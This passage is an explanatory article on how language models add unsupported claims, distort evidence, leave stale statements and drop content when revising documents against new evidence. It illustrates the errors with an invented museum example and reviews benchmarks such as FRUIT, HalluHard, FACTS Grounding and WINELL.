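# How language models invent and distort claims when revising a document against new evidence

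## What revising a document against evidence requires

Revising a document against new evidence means changing it to agree with information its author lacked, and leaving the rest of it alone. Encyclopedia articles, technical manuals, intelligence reports and medical guidelines all need such revision, and writers increasingly use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do it. The model, called the editor model in this role, receives the old document and the new source material (the evidence) and returns a new version. That version can read smoothly and still contain statements that neither input supports, misreport the evidence, or omit a paragraph that nobody wanted to remove.

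Logan, Passos and colleagues (2021), in *FRUIT*, gave the task its name, "faithfully reflecting updated information in text". Let A be the old text, E the collection of evidence and A′ the revised text. A good A′ meets four conditions:

- Every claim in A′ has backing in A or in E.
- No claim in A′ contradicts E.
- Every claim in A that E does not affect survives in A′.
- A′ includes whatever in E matters to a document of this kind.

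Logan and colleagues reduce most of this to one rule, that the output must be faithful to both the old article and the evidence, except where the evidence invalidates something in the article. The requirement to include what "matters" is looser than the rest, because evidence often contains details that don't belong in the document and that the revision must leave out.

Atomic claims, single statements of fact that a reader can check separately, are a convenient unit for checking a revision. "The museum opened in 1998 and has 12 galleries" contains two. Martin and Van Durme (2026), in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, break both the document and the evidence into such claims, then label each claim from the evidence as covered by the document, in conflict with it, or absent from it. A covered claim needs no edit, and an absent one may need a new sentence. When there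 is a conflict, someone has to decide whether to believe the document or the evidence, and Martin and Van Durme flag these cases for a human reviewer. The plain version of the task avoids this decision by giving the evidence priority.

### Why summarising is easier

A summariser works from one source. A sentence is acceptable if the source supports it, and the summary is meant to leave things out. A model that writes an article from scratch using many sources has more to combine, but it still has no earlier text to damage.

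When a model revises a document, it can make an error by copying a sentence that new evidence has made outdated, or by removing a sentence without any justification in the evidence. The model therefore has to judge correctly whether the evidence affects each old claim. Most evidence has no bearing on most of the document, and the model has to keep the claims that the evidence doesn't affect. But evidence can falsify a claim without sharing a single word or number with it, so a search for matching phrases will miss some of the claims that need to change.

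Two trivial strategies each meet some of the four conditions. Returning the document unchanged loses nothing and invents nothing. Discarding the document and writing up only the evidence leaves no outdated sentences. The second strategy has a parallel in the logic of belief change, which studies how a body of beliefs should absorb a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes an operation that, whenever a new sentence contradicts the old beliefs, discards all of them and keeps only the new sentence and its logical consequences. This operation satisfies the standard postulates for rational revision, so logicians had to propose further postulates to protect beliefs unrelated to the new information. Similarly, an instruction to reflect the evidence and avoid contradictions does not, taken literally, require keeping any of the old text.

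### How a language model produces the new version

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "so long and thanks for", after which "all" is likely and "of" is unlikely. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Each token therefore depends on the prompt (the text the user supplies) and on everything the model has generated so far.

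The prompt for a revision contains the old document, the evidence and an instruction. The model uses the same process to copy old sentences, restate the evidence and add material from elsewhere. If the user asks for the complete document, the model also regenerates the sentences that should stay the same, token by token, and it can alter any of them.

During training, a language model learns to predict tokens from an enormous body of text, and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, come to encode facts about the world. Researchers call this store of facts parametric memory. It lets a model give the location of the Louvre without a source in the prompt. Parametric memory is fixed when training ends. As Jurafsky and Martin point out in the chapter *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), it contains nothing about later events or about private documents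 that were not in the training text.

The remedy is evidence conditioning, which means putting the missing information into the prompt so that the probabilities of the next tokens depend on it. A person can paste in the evidence, or a program can retrieve it by searching a collection or the web. Combining retrieval with text generation is called retrieval-augmented generation, after *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). That paper pairs a model's parametric memory, stored in its weights, with a searchable "non-parametric" memory that people can inspect and replace as the world changes.

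Retrieval and evidence conditioning fail at different points. A search may return the wrong page, or the model may have the right page in its prompt and still write something else. Even when evidence is supplied, old facts in the model's parametric memory, learned in training, still influence the output probabilities, as does the old document, which may well repeat them.

### Faithfulness and factuality

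A revision is faithful if it agrees with the supplied text and evidence, and factual if it agrees with the real world. A revision with one of these properties usually has the other, but it can have either one alone.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguished faithfulness from factuality in summaries of news articles. In one of their examples, a model summarizing a BBC article about the race for mayor of London added the election year, "2016", which was correct but unsupported by the article. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, give a clearer example in which a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, a user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris". That answer is true but unfaithful to the document, which supports only the false answer "Mars". A faithful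 revision is therefore only as factual as its evidence, and it will repeat a misprint in that evidence.

The word "hallucination" obscures this difference because researchers disagree on what it means. Jurafsky and Martin use it for a response that is unfaithful to the facts of the world. *HalluLens*, by Bang and colleagues, reserves it for output that is inconsistent with the input or the training data. A model whose training data end in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics after Paris has held the 2024 Games. That is a hallucination under the first definition, but under the second the model is merely out of date. Under either definition, the word gives little information about what went wrong in a revised document.

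Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported addition is an error. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions in summaries if they are factual and improve the summary. People also draw on background knowledge when they write summaries, which makes a sports report, for example, richer. Logan and colleagues take a stricter view for revision: new material should come from the evidence, not from the model's training. The stricter view seems right for this task. People revise documents because facts have changed, and what the model learned in training may predate the change. A reviewer who has only the old document and the evidence also can't tell a true addition from a false one without a new search. However, the stricter rule excludes some harmless and useful context.

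### The errors, in an invented example

The museum in this example and all its figures are invented. An article about the museum contains five claims. An editor model receives two new pieces of evidence, one about a new wing and one about attendance, and produces a faulty revision.

| Subject | Old article | Evidence | Faulty revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1998 | nothing | 1998 |
| Who runs it | the city council | nothing | nothing |
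| Galleries | 12 | 18 in total, with a new wing that opened in May 2026 | 18, with a new wing that opened in May 2026 |
| Cost of the wing | nothing | nothing | $40 million |
| Visitors | 200,000 a year | 450,000 in 2025 | 450,000 in 2026 |
| Attendance record | never a quarter of a million | 450,000 in 2025 | never a quarter of a million |

The revision correctly changes the gallery count to match the evidence and keeps the old opening date, which the evidence does not affect.

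The $40 million figure is an **unsupported claim**, meaning that neither the old article nor the evidence supports it, though it may be true. Articles about new museum wings often give the cost, so a price is a likely continuation of the sentence even if the prompt doesn't contain one. Maynez and colleagues call such additions extrinsic because they come from outside the source.

Moving the 450,000 visitors to 2026 is an example of **distorted evidence**, an error Logan and colleagues define as paraphrasing or combining claims from the evidence in a way that changes their meaning. Maynez and colleagues call this kind of error an intrinsic hallucination. The number comes from the item about attendance and the year from the item about the wing, and only the combination is wrong. This can be harder to spot than the invented price, since anyone who searches the evidence for "450,000" will find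 it. The wrong year would also lead readers to conclude that the new wing drew the crowds, when the crowds came the year before it opened.

The sentence about never reaching a quarter of a million is a **stale claim**, one that remains in the document after new evidence has made it false. It does not contain the old figure of 200,000, so replacing that figure wherever it occurs would leave the sentence unchanged. To catch it, an editor has to compare 450,000 with 250,000 and notice that "never" includes 2025. The faulty revision contradicts itself because it reports 450,000 visitors in one place and states in another that the museum has never had 250,000.

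*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) studies this kind of dependence in scientific manuscripts. If the size of a dataset changes from 215 documents to 80, the phrase "a few hundred items" becomes false, even though it repeats neither number. The paper sorts a manuscript's sentences into three groups. Direct targets state the changed fact, required updates depend on it for their meaning, and protected sentences are unrelated to it. In the museum article, the yearly visitor figure is a direct target of the new attendance number, the "never" sentence is a required update, and the sentences about 1998 and the council are protected. Propagation means changing everything that depends on a changed fact.

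Dropping the mention of the council is an example of **lost content**. The evidence contains nothing about who runs the museum, so the claim should have stayed. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same error with a report whose revision makes the requested change but drops earlier material unrelated to the request. Such losses are easy to miss because the new text reads well without the missing sentence, and only a comparison with the old version reveals them. A revision's preservation is the degree to which it keeps unaffected content.

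**Evidence ignored** is the failure to take in relevant new information. The faulty revision has no clear case of it, but would if it left out the new wing. This error often occurs together with a stale claim. For example, an article that still gives 12 galleries omits the new total and keeps the old one. But each error can occur alone. A revision that deletes the gallery count without replacing it has no stale count but omits the new total. The faulty museum revision shows the reverse, because it includes the 450,000 visitors but keeps the "never" sentence. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), a study of revised clinical guidelines, likewise separates keeping outdated guidance from failing to take in the new. Not every omission counts as evidence ignored. If the evidence had also listed the new café's opening hours, an encyclopedia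 article could leave them out.

A correct version would say only that the museum opened in 1998, the city council runs it, a new wing brought the number of galleries to 18 in May 2026, and 450,000 people visited in 2025. It would omit the "never" sentence.

### Correcting the record or recording a change

How to handle an old claim also depends on why it is wrong. In the theory of belief change, Katsuno and Mendelzon's *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), first published in 1991, distinguishes *revision*, when somebody learns more about a world that has stayed the same, from *update*, when the world has changed. In ordinary usage, "revising a document" covers both.

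The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a table that has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. Someone who then learns that there is a book can conclude that there is no magazine. That conclusion doesn't follow if they learn instead that a person has since put a book on the table, because the magazine may have been there all along. Attaching a time to each statement is one way to keep the cases apart, since a claim about the table earlier then doesn't conflict with a claim about the table now.

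The museum's count of 12 galleries needs an update. It was correct until May 2026, so an editor may keep it as history: "the museum had 12 galleries until a new wing opened". If the evidence had instead shown that the museum opened in 1996, the stated date of 1998 would always have been wrong. Changing the tense would not fix it, and any sentence that relied on it, such as one about a twentieth anniversary in 2018, would need correcting too. Martin and Van Durme apply this distinction to documents. They treat adding facts from other language editions of Wikipedia to an English article as revision, and keeping a report current as new sources appear as update. An editor model that confuses the two can delete a true piece of history or present a mistake as something that used to be true.

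## Supplying the evidence and how far it reduces invention

Tests of how well evidence works need to measure whether the model received the right evidence, whether it used that evidence, and whether it added anything else, such as the $40 million price in the museum example. Published scores often combine these three measurements.

Huang (2026) reviews 116 works in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* and points out that a failed search, misplaced trust in a source and neglect of a passage can all lead to the same wrong answer. Experimenters can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Giving the model a passage that people have verified removes the search from the experiment. Swapping in a plausible but false passage shows whether the model follows the text it is given, and moving the passage within an otherwise identical prompt shows whether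 its position matters. Without such controls, experimenters can't tell whether a gain came from finding a missing passage or from making better use of one the model already had.

### A test made from Wikipedia's edit history

In *FRUIT*, Logan and colleagues removed the search step and gave models the evidence directly. They compared copies of English Wikipedia from different dates to collect many sets of an old text, new evidence and a revised text. The training examples cover edits from November 2019 to November 2020, and the test examples cover edits from then until June 2021. The earlier version of an article's introduction served as the old text, and the later version as the reference answer.

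The evidence came from other articles in the encyclopedia. If, between the two dates, somebody added a footballer to another article's table of transfers, the new row became evidence about the footballer. Sentences and list entries could also be evidence, and hyperlinks showed which person or thing each mention referred to.

Many Wikipedia edits only polish the style. To filter these out, the program kept an article only if its later introduction named at least one entity (a person, place, organisation and so on) that the earlier one did not. It then treated an item of evidence as support for a changed sentence if both mentioned the added entity. This rule is crude because two texts can mention the same football club but make different claims about it.

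The dataset has 114,000 articles for training and 54,000 for testing, with about seven items of evidence each. In about 80% of cases, the Wikipedia editors had left some of that evidence out. Nine annotators then spent roughly 500 hours correcting 914 test cases. They removed every statement in the reference that neither the old article nor the evidence supported, and another annotator checked their work.

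ROUGE, a common score for generated text, counts the words or word sequences that a text shares with a reference. Most of a revised article should match the old one, so the old article already shares most of its words with the reference. The unchanged article scores 78.1 out of 100 for single words, while T5-Large, a language model that rewrote the whole introduction, scores 57.0. Logan and colleagues therefore introduced UpdateROUGE, which scores only the changed sentences, so an unchanged article gets 0.

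They measured invention by counting **unsupported entity tokens**, which belong to entities in the model's changed sentences but appear in neither the old article nor the evidence. Two further scores compare the model's changes with the reference. Entity precision is the share of the model's entity tokens that also appear in the reference's entities, and entity recall is the share of the reference's entity tokens that the model included.

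A low score for invention means little unless the update also contains the information it should. A model that changes nothing scores zero, because the score counts only unsupported tokens in changed sentences. A program that pastes all the evidence onto the end of the old article also scores zero, because every name in its output came from its input.

The count also misses errors in what a sentence claims about a name, because it only checks whether the name occurs somewhere in the input. The museum revision that moves 450,000 visitors from 2025 to 2026 would pass, since the evidence contains both numbers. Logan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can overrate a model that picks the right entities but gets the relation between them wrong.

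### The same model with and without evidence

Logan and colleagues trained two versions of T5-Large on the Wikipedia examples, one given only the old article and the other given both the old article and the evidence. All the test edits were more recent than the models' training data, so the models could not have learned the new information in training. The table gives both models' results on the 914 corrected cases, along with those of EDIT5, a modified T5.

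| System | UpdateROUGE (single words) | Entity precision | Entity recall | Unsupported entity tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old article, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Old article plus all evidence | 18.8 | 37.9 | 64.9 | 0.00 |
| T5-Large without evidence | 31.1 | 52.7 | 44.9 | 2.67 |
| T5-Large with evidence | 44.3 | 62.2 | 50.7 | 2.34 |
| EDIT5-Large with evidence | 46.3 | 67.2 | 53.1 | 1.54 |
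| EDIT5-3B with evidence | 47.4 | 69.9 | 52.5 | 1.58 |

Giving T5-Large the evidence improved every score, but by very different amounts. The model wrote more of the right names, and entity precision rose by nearly ten points. It still wrote almost as many names that had no source, with unsupported tokens falling only from 2.67 to 2.34, or about an eighth.

The size of that fall is uncertain. On the larger test set, which no annotator had corrected, unsupported tokens fell from 2.33 to 1.63, a drop of 30%. This count isn't adjusted for length, so a model that writes more can invent at a lower rate without its score improving. However, the model without evidence was trained to write new information about a subject from an old article alone, which effectively trained it to guess, so evidence should look good by comparison. Most of the invention remained on both test sets.

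### Copying sentences and naming the evidence

T5 writes the complete introduction again, including the sentences that should stay the same. EDIT5 instead writes a short marker for each sentence it keeps, and the original sentence then replaces the marker. It writes out only new or changed sentences. Before each of these, it lists the numbers of the evidence items it is about to use, and a program deletes those numbers from the finished text.

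Logan and colleagues illustrate the format with an article about Tom Kristensson, a Swedish rally driver. The output begins with the number of the second evidence item and a new version of the opening sentence, which places Kristensson in the Junior World Championship. Two markers then keep two old sentences. Next, the output gives the number of the first item and a new sentence about finishing second in the 2019 season, followed by the number of the second item and a new sentence about winning the 2020 title.

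Both changes limit the model's opportunities for error. It can't distort a sentence that it doesn't regenerate. And since each token depends on the tokens before it, writing an item's number first should make words from that item more likely to follow. With the same evidence, EDIT5-Large left 1.54 unsupported tokens, compared with 2.34 for T5-Large. The new format removed 0.80, more than twice the 0.33 that adding the evidence had removed.

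Naming the evidence reduced invention more than the copy markers did. Removing the copy markers raised the count for EDIT5-Large from 1.54 to 1.66, while removing the evidence numbers raised it to 1.89. Larger models did not reliably invent less. EDIT5-3B, with about three billion parameters, did no better on this measure than EDIT5-Large, and the smallest version invented less than the next larger one.

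A model can use more of the evidence and also invent more. In a further experiment, Logan and colleagues turned the reference revision into instructions that told EDIT5-Large which sentences to keep, edit, delete or add, and which evidence to use for each. Entity recall rose from 53.1 to 64.5 and precision rose to 70.5, but unsupported tokens also rose from 1.54 to 2.42, slightly worse than plain T5 with evidence. The instructions may have forced the model to write sentences it would otherwise have skipped, and it may have filled them with whatever seemed likely. If so, telling a model to update a particular passage can itself lead it to invent claims.

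### What the errors looked like

Automatic counts miss a lot, so Logan and colleagues also read a random sample of 100 revisions by EDIT5-3B. In 50 of them, the article or the evidence supported everything the model wrote. Another 35 contained at least one unsupported claim, and in 14 the model made no update. (The published figures add up to 99.) Of the revisions that made an update, about two in five contained an unsupported claim.

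Of the 35 faulty revisions, 21 had wrong numbers or dates, 14 made claims unrelated to the evidence, and 11 distorted the evidence. Some had more than one of these faults. Even the 50 supported revisions were often poor updates. Twenty-two lacked material that the reference included, and 15 had material that the reference left out.

In one of the paper's examples, the article describes Holli Sullivan as a member of the Indiana House of Representatives. The evidence shows that Sullivan has since become Indiana's secretary of state, and a table lists March 16, 2021 as the date of taking office. EDIT5 added a sentence about the appointment but dated it January 2020. That date is impossible because the same sentence has Sullivan finishing the term of Connie Lawson, who announced plans to resign in February 2021. The model also left the opening sentence unchanged, so the article still places Sullivan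 in the House. The prompt already contained the correct date and the new office, so better search could not have prevented either error.

Other revisions went well. For the cinematographer Isidore Mankofsky, the evidence included an entry under "11" in a list of deaths in March 2021. EDIT5 combined the day with the month and year, added the date of death to the article and changed "is" to "was". For the rugby player Mike McMeeken, one table dated a transfer to June 2020 and another table dated it to December 2020. EDIT5 updated the club he played for and gave no date, which was less informative than the reference but avoided the conflict.

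### How training can teach a model to invent

The training examples were part of the problem. By the shared-name rule, evidence supported only about a third of the edits (135,000 of 407,000). Some of the rest were changes of style. Others added facts that Wikipedia's editors took from sources outside the collected evidence, and Logan and colleagues warn that these additions can teach a model to hallucinate.

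An edit to the article on Joshua King, a Norwegian footballer, shows how a model can learn to invent details. The edit comes from the test set, but the training set contains others of the same kind. A Wikipedia editor wrote that King had joined Everton "in a deadline day deal". The evidence includes the transfer and its date but no mention of a deadline. Training on evidence and an edit like these shifts a model's parameters to make the extra phrase more likely, although nothing in the input supports it. The model can learn that sentences about transfers tend to contain such details without learning when deadlines fall, so it may supply one the next time.

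One third overstates how common the problem is, because it includes harmless edits that the rule failed to match. When the annotators corrected their 914 cases, they kept about 90% of the entity tokens in the changed sentences, which suggests that roughly a tenth belonged to unsupported names. Logan and colleagues did not train a version on supported edits alone, so their results can't show how much of EDIT5's invention came from training on unsupported ones.

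Removing such claims can also introduce errors. The Wikipedia sentence accurately described King as returning "to the top flight with a move to Everton". The annotator cut the parts without support, leaving "he returned to Everton". This misleadingly implies that he had been at the club before, though the article mentions no earlier spell there.

### Newer models that search for themselves

FRUIT dates from 2021 and used small models that Logan and colleagues had trained only for this task. Current chatbots revise documents on instruction and can often search the web as they work. Newer studies of document writing include one by Martin and Van Durme on adding facts to existing documents and one by Chen and colleagues, who found that research agents lost citations when revising their reports even with access to search. The recent comparison described next tests models with and without search,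 but on answering questions rather than revising documents.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model, playing the user, asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The model under test had to cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge then broke the answers into individual claims, fetched the cited sources in full where it could, and checked whether each source existed and was the right one, and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge searched each whole answer for software packages and functions that don't exist.

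The table gives the percentage of claims that failed or, for programming, of whole answers.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
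| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers. T5-Large gained much less from its evidence, but the tests measure different things. In *HalluHard*, a model without search has to cite from memory. A true claim with a wrong citation counts as a failure, so a rate of 84% doesn't mean that 84% of the claims were false.

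The rate rose with search in two comparisons, for Claude on programming and for GPT-5.2 on legal cases. Each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 answers, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but search brought no clear benefit in either comparison. On the legal questions, reasoning alone had already cut GPT-5.2's rate from 46.4% to 33.5%, and adding search did not lower it further.

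On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a wrong or nonexistent source from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Most of the remaining failures were therefore claims that cited a real source but misreported it or went beyond it. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cites a real paper about a question set called SimpleQA and describes the set as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

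Some of these failures may have occurred because the models could not open PDF files from their search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model may have found the right paper, seen little of it and made up the rest. *HalluHard* can't distinguish this from a model that had the full text and misreported it. Giving the models the papers, as Huang suggests doing with verified passages, would distinguish the two cases. The judge is also fallible. On about 120 claims that people had checked, it agreed with them 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim.

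On the questions that required citations, error rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later. The models' input included their own earlier mistakes, and the same can happen when an editor model receives its own earlier draft as the old document.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but obscure. The models more often declined to answer about the invented ones and more often guessed about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure subjects appear just enough in the training text to prompt a guess. If that explanation is right, a model writing from memory is more likely to guess about a small local museum than about one that doesn't exist.

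An editor model that searches for updates to an outdated document may copy an outdated name into its query. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article about a test of chatbots on news questions in February 2026, reports that a wrong name in a question makes a correct answer harder to reach. Complicated questions also limit how much search helps. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested questions that need two steps, such as finding the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. Gemini models of the time answered 30% correctly without search and only 38% with it.

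### When the model already has the document

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models with the source text already in the prompt, so a failed search can't cause errors. Cheng and colleagues updated the test's judges in December 2025. Each task contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. Most of the published examples ask for an answer or a summary. Some tasks ask for a document to be rewritten, but the published score pools them with the others. Because every task supplies its document, the test shows how much models get wrong when they have the evidence, but not how much the evidence helped.

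Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, act as judges. A response fails if even one of its informative claims lacks support in the prompt, so the scores are much harsher than a percentage of claims and can't be compared with the rates from *HalluHard*. The judges also fail vague answers, such as explaining a fall in revenue by saying the company "faced challenges", which is faithful to almost any financial report. Without this rule, a model could score well by saying very little, just as an unchanged article gets a perfect score of zero unsupported tokens in *FRUIT*.

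Even with the document supplied, the best model in this group, Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed about a quarter of the tasks, with 74.2% of its responses passing. The pass rate was 69.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, 50.0% for GPT-5.1 and 36.2% for OpenAI's o3.

These percentages are rough. On 320 responses that people had also rated, the two judges agreed with the human verdict 76% and 72% of the time. People rated about 79% of the responses good, so approving every response would have matched their verdicts more often than either judge did. Cheng and colleagues chose these judges because they best balanced recognising good responses with catching bad ones, but both still approved many bad ones.

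The leaderboard also tests what models can recall without a document or search, and models that recall more do not necessarily keep closer to a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.1% of the recall questions correctly, compared with 30.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash passed almost twice as many of the tasks with a document. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, recall rose from 63.2% to 76.4%, while the score for keeping to the document fell from 74.2% to 69.0%.

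## Choosing what to take from the sources

The evidence can fully support a claim that still doesn't belong in the document. Suppose a newspaper report on the invented museum gives the new gallery count, repeats that the museum opened in 1998, quotes a critic who calls the new wing a triumph, lists the café's opening hours and ends with two paragraphs about a rival museum. The gallery count should go in the article, which already has the opening date. The café's hours are unnecessary, and the rival museum has its own article. If the critic's verdict is included, it has to be presented as the critic's opinion.

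An editor model has to choose which of these claims to keep and find the right section for each. A check for unsupported claims can't measure how well the model does this, because a revision that copied the whole newspaper report would pass.

### A system that finds its own updates

Reddy, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *WINELL*, describe a system that searches the web for news about the subject of a Wikipedia article and proposes edits for a person to review. It works in four steps:

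1. A language model reads the article and writes criteria for each section, listing the kinds of fact that belong there. "Early life" takes biographical background, for instance, and "Professional career" takes milestones.
2. The system searches for a news article, extracts possible updates from it and matches each one to a section.
3. It compares each update with the section's current text and with the updates it has already collected, then ignores it, adds it or replaces something with it. If an update is trivial or a duplicate, the next search looks at other aspects of the subject.
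4. An editor model works each accepted update into the relevant paragraph.

Even a passage that reports an important fact usually contains other material, so the editor model still has to choose what to use from it in the last step. Reddy and colleagues therefore tested this step separately. They collected more than 20,000 human edits to Wikipedia and kept fewer than 2,000 for training and testing. Many of the web pages the human editors had cited were missing or unreadable, so GPT-4o wrote substitute passages of three or four sentences. Each contained the facts from the human edit, plus commentary that GPT-4o made up.

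The test used one edit from each of more than 600 subjects. Key facts were those in both the passage and the human revision but not in the old paragraph, and commentary was opinion that appeared only in the passage. The models were instructed to include objective news, leave out opinions and change as little as possible.

| Editor model | Key facts included | Commentary included | Words changed |
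|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0% | 32.5% | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 46.0% | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 53.1% | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 86.0% | 110.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on human edits | 90.7% | 20.1% | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on human edits | 91.7% | 18.7% | 49.8 |

Among the four models without extra training, the ones that included more facts also included more commentary, so the four seem to have differed mainly in how much of the passage they copied. After training on human edits, however, the Llama model included about as many key facts as GPT-4o but only about a third as much commentary.

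Commentary copied from a source passage counts as supported because the passage contains it, but it is still a fault in an encyclopedia article. The model can also distort the commentary by dropping its attribution. If "a critic called the wing a triumph" becomes "the wing is a triumph", the article states as fact what the source only attributed to a critic.

The trained models had an advantage in this test because they had practised on passages that GPT-4o wrote in the same way. They may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's filler, and real journalism often mixes fact and opinion in a single phrase. The scoring also counted a fact as included if its words or their equivalent appeared in the paragraph, even if the sentence around them was wrong. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may follow the instruction better.

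### Matching what human editors chose

Reddy and colleagues then ran the whole system on 45 popular Wikipedia pages, to which people had made more than 1,400 factual edits during 2024. The system worked through the year in two-week periods and could use only news from the current period. GPT-4o split each human edit into atomic claims, and the score was the share of those claims that the system's edits contained.

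| Version of the system | Found anywhere in the article | Found in the same section |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 34.4% | 15.4% |
| Without section criteria | 33.0% | 15.2% |
| With a single search query | 21.5% | 9.5% |
| Given the sources that people had cited | 62.2% | 30.6% |

Better search would help, since coverage nearly doubled when the system received the right sources. But even then it missed more than a third of what people had added, and it put only about half of the matching claims in the section people had chosen. Some of these differences are not mistakes, because two good editors can pick different facts from the same article or put the same fact in different places.

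The score measures how much of the human edits a model's edit covers, not whether the model invented anything. An edit with all the right facts and an invented price would score as well as the same edit without the price.

Five experienced Wikipedia editors also reviewed 100 of the system's edits. They accepted 68% unchanged and 29% with changes, and rejected 3%. They marked 6.5% for subjective content and another 6.5% for changes too minor to matter. The reviewers could consult the cited article but were not asked to check every claim against it, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure how well the article supports the edits either.

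### Splitting the sources into claims first

WINELL's editor model reads ordinary prose. Martin and Van Durme turn the evidence into a list of atomic claims before any rewriting begins. They call the result a Knowledge Pull Request, after the "pull request" in software development, a proposed change that colleagues inspect before it becomes part of a program. A language model words each claim so that it makes sense on its own, then labels it as covered by the old document, in conflict with it or absent from it. Three steps follow:

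1. **Filter.** Covered claims drop out, and conflicting claims go to a human reviewer. If the document answers a particular request, absent claims that have no bearing on the request drop out too.
2. **Assign.** Each remaining claim goes to an existing section or, if none fits, to a new one.
3. **Rewrite.** The model rewrites only the sections that have received claims.

The reviewer gets a list of the proposed claims as well as the changes to the text, and can reject a claim or restore one that the filter removed.

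In their first experiment, Martin and Van Durme revised 599 English Wikipedia articles using articles on the same subjects in 49 other languages. They compared the full method with two simpler ones. One rewrote each section from the raw text of the relevant sources, much as WINELL does. The other split the sources into claims but gave the model every claim assigned to a section, without filtering. All three methods used the same language model, Qwen3.5-27B.

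| Form of the evidence | Precision | Source claims included | Old claims retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 0.837 | 0.716 | 0.946 |
| All claims | 0.853 | 0.786 | 0.943 |
| Filtered claims | 0.878 | 0.891 | 0.950 |

Precision here is the share of claims in the added sentences that the foreign-language articles support.

All three methods had the same sources, so better search can't explain the differences. Going from raw text to filtered claims cut the share of source claims left out by more than three fifths, from 28.4% to 10.9%. The share of added claims without support fell by a quarter, from 16.3% to 12.2%, and retention hardly changed. Changing the form of the evidence therefore did much more to get facts into the article than to prevent unsupported claims.

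A list may help because the model doesn't have to find the new facts in a long passage while also writing. Filtering then removes claims that the article already makes. Martin and Van Durme observe that without filtering, the model rewrote text that didn't need to change, which also gave a reviewer more separate edits to approve.

These scores do not show that the filtered method chose well. The second column counts every claim in the sources, so it rewards a method for including as much as possible. The Wikipedia experiment had no relevance filter, because the foreign-language articles were already written to similar encyclopedia guidelines. The revised articles were on average 2.3 times as long as the originals, and nobody asked Wikipedia's editors whether they wanted the additions. Qwen3.5-27B also judged the precision of its own writing.

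The ranking was the same when seven other models answered questions about facts that the original English articles lacked or contradicted. Their average accuracy was 29.5% with the original article in the prompt, 48.4% with the version written from raw text, 58.5% with the version from all claims and 69.2% with the version from filtered claims. On questions about the original English content, accuracy fell from 92.0% to about 88% with all three revisions, so each revision made some of the old information harder to use.

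Martin and Van Durme also compared the revised articles with web search, using 100 questions that several open models could not answer from memory. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 38% with web search, and 41% when the questions were translated into the language of the source. It answered 62% with the filtered-claims article in its prompt instead of web search. The comparison favours the article because the questions came from the same sources as the revision. But those sources were public Wikipedia pages, and search still often failed to produce the answer.

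Splitting sources into claims can introduce errors. In a separate check of about 357,000 claims extracted from foreign-language sentences, 9.2% contained information that was not in the sentence and 0.9% contradicted it. Translation was not the main cause, because the rate of added information was 10.0% when both the sentence and the claim were in English. The true rate of added information may be lower, because the model that extracted the claims had the whole paragraph while the judge had only one sentence. A claim that correctly replaced "he" with a name from the previous sentence could therefore count as an invention. Errors introduced at this stage are hard to catch later, because the model that rewrites the section treats the claims as evidence.

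### Updating a report as new sources arrive

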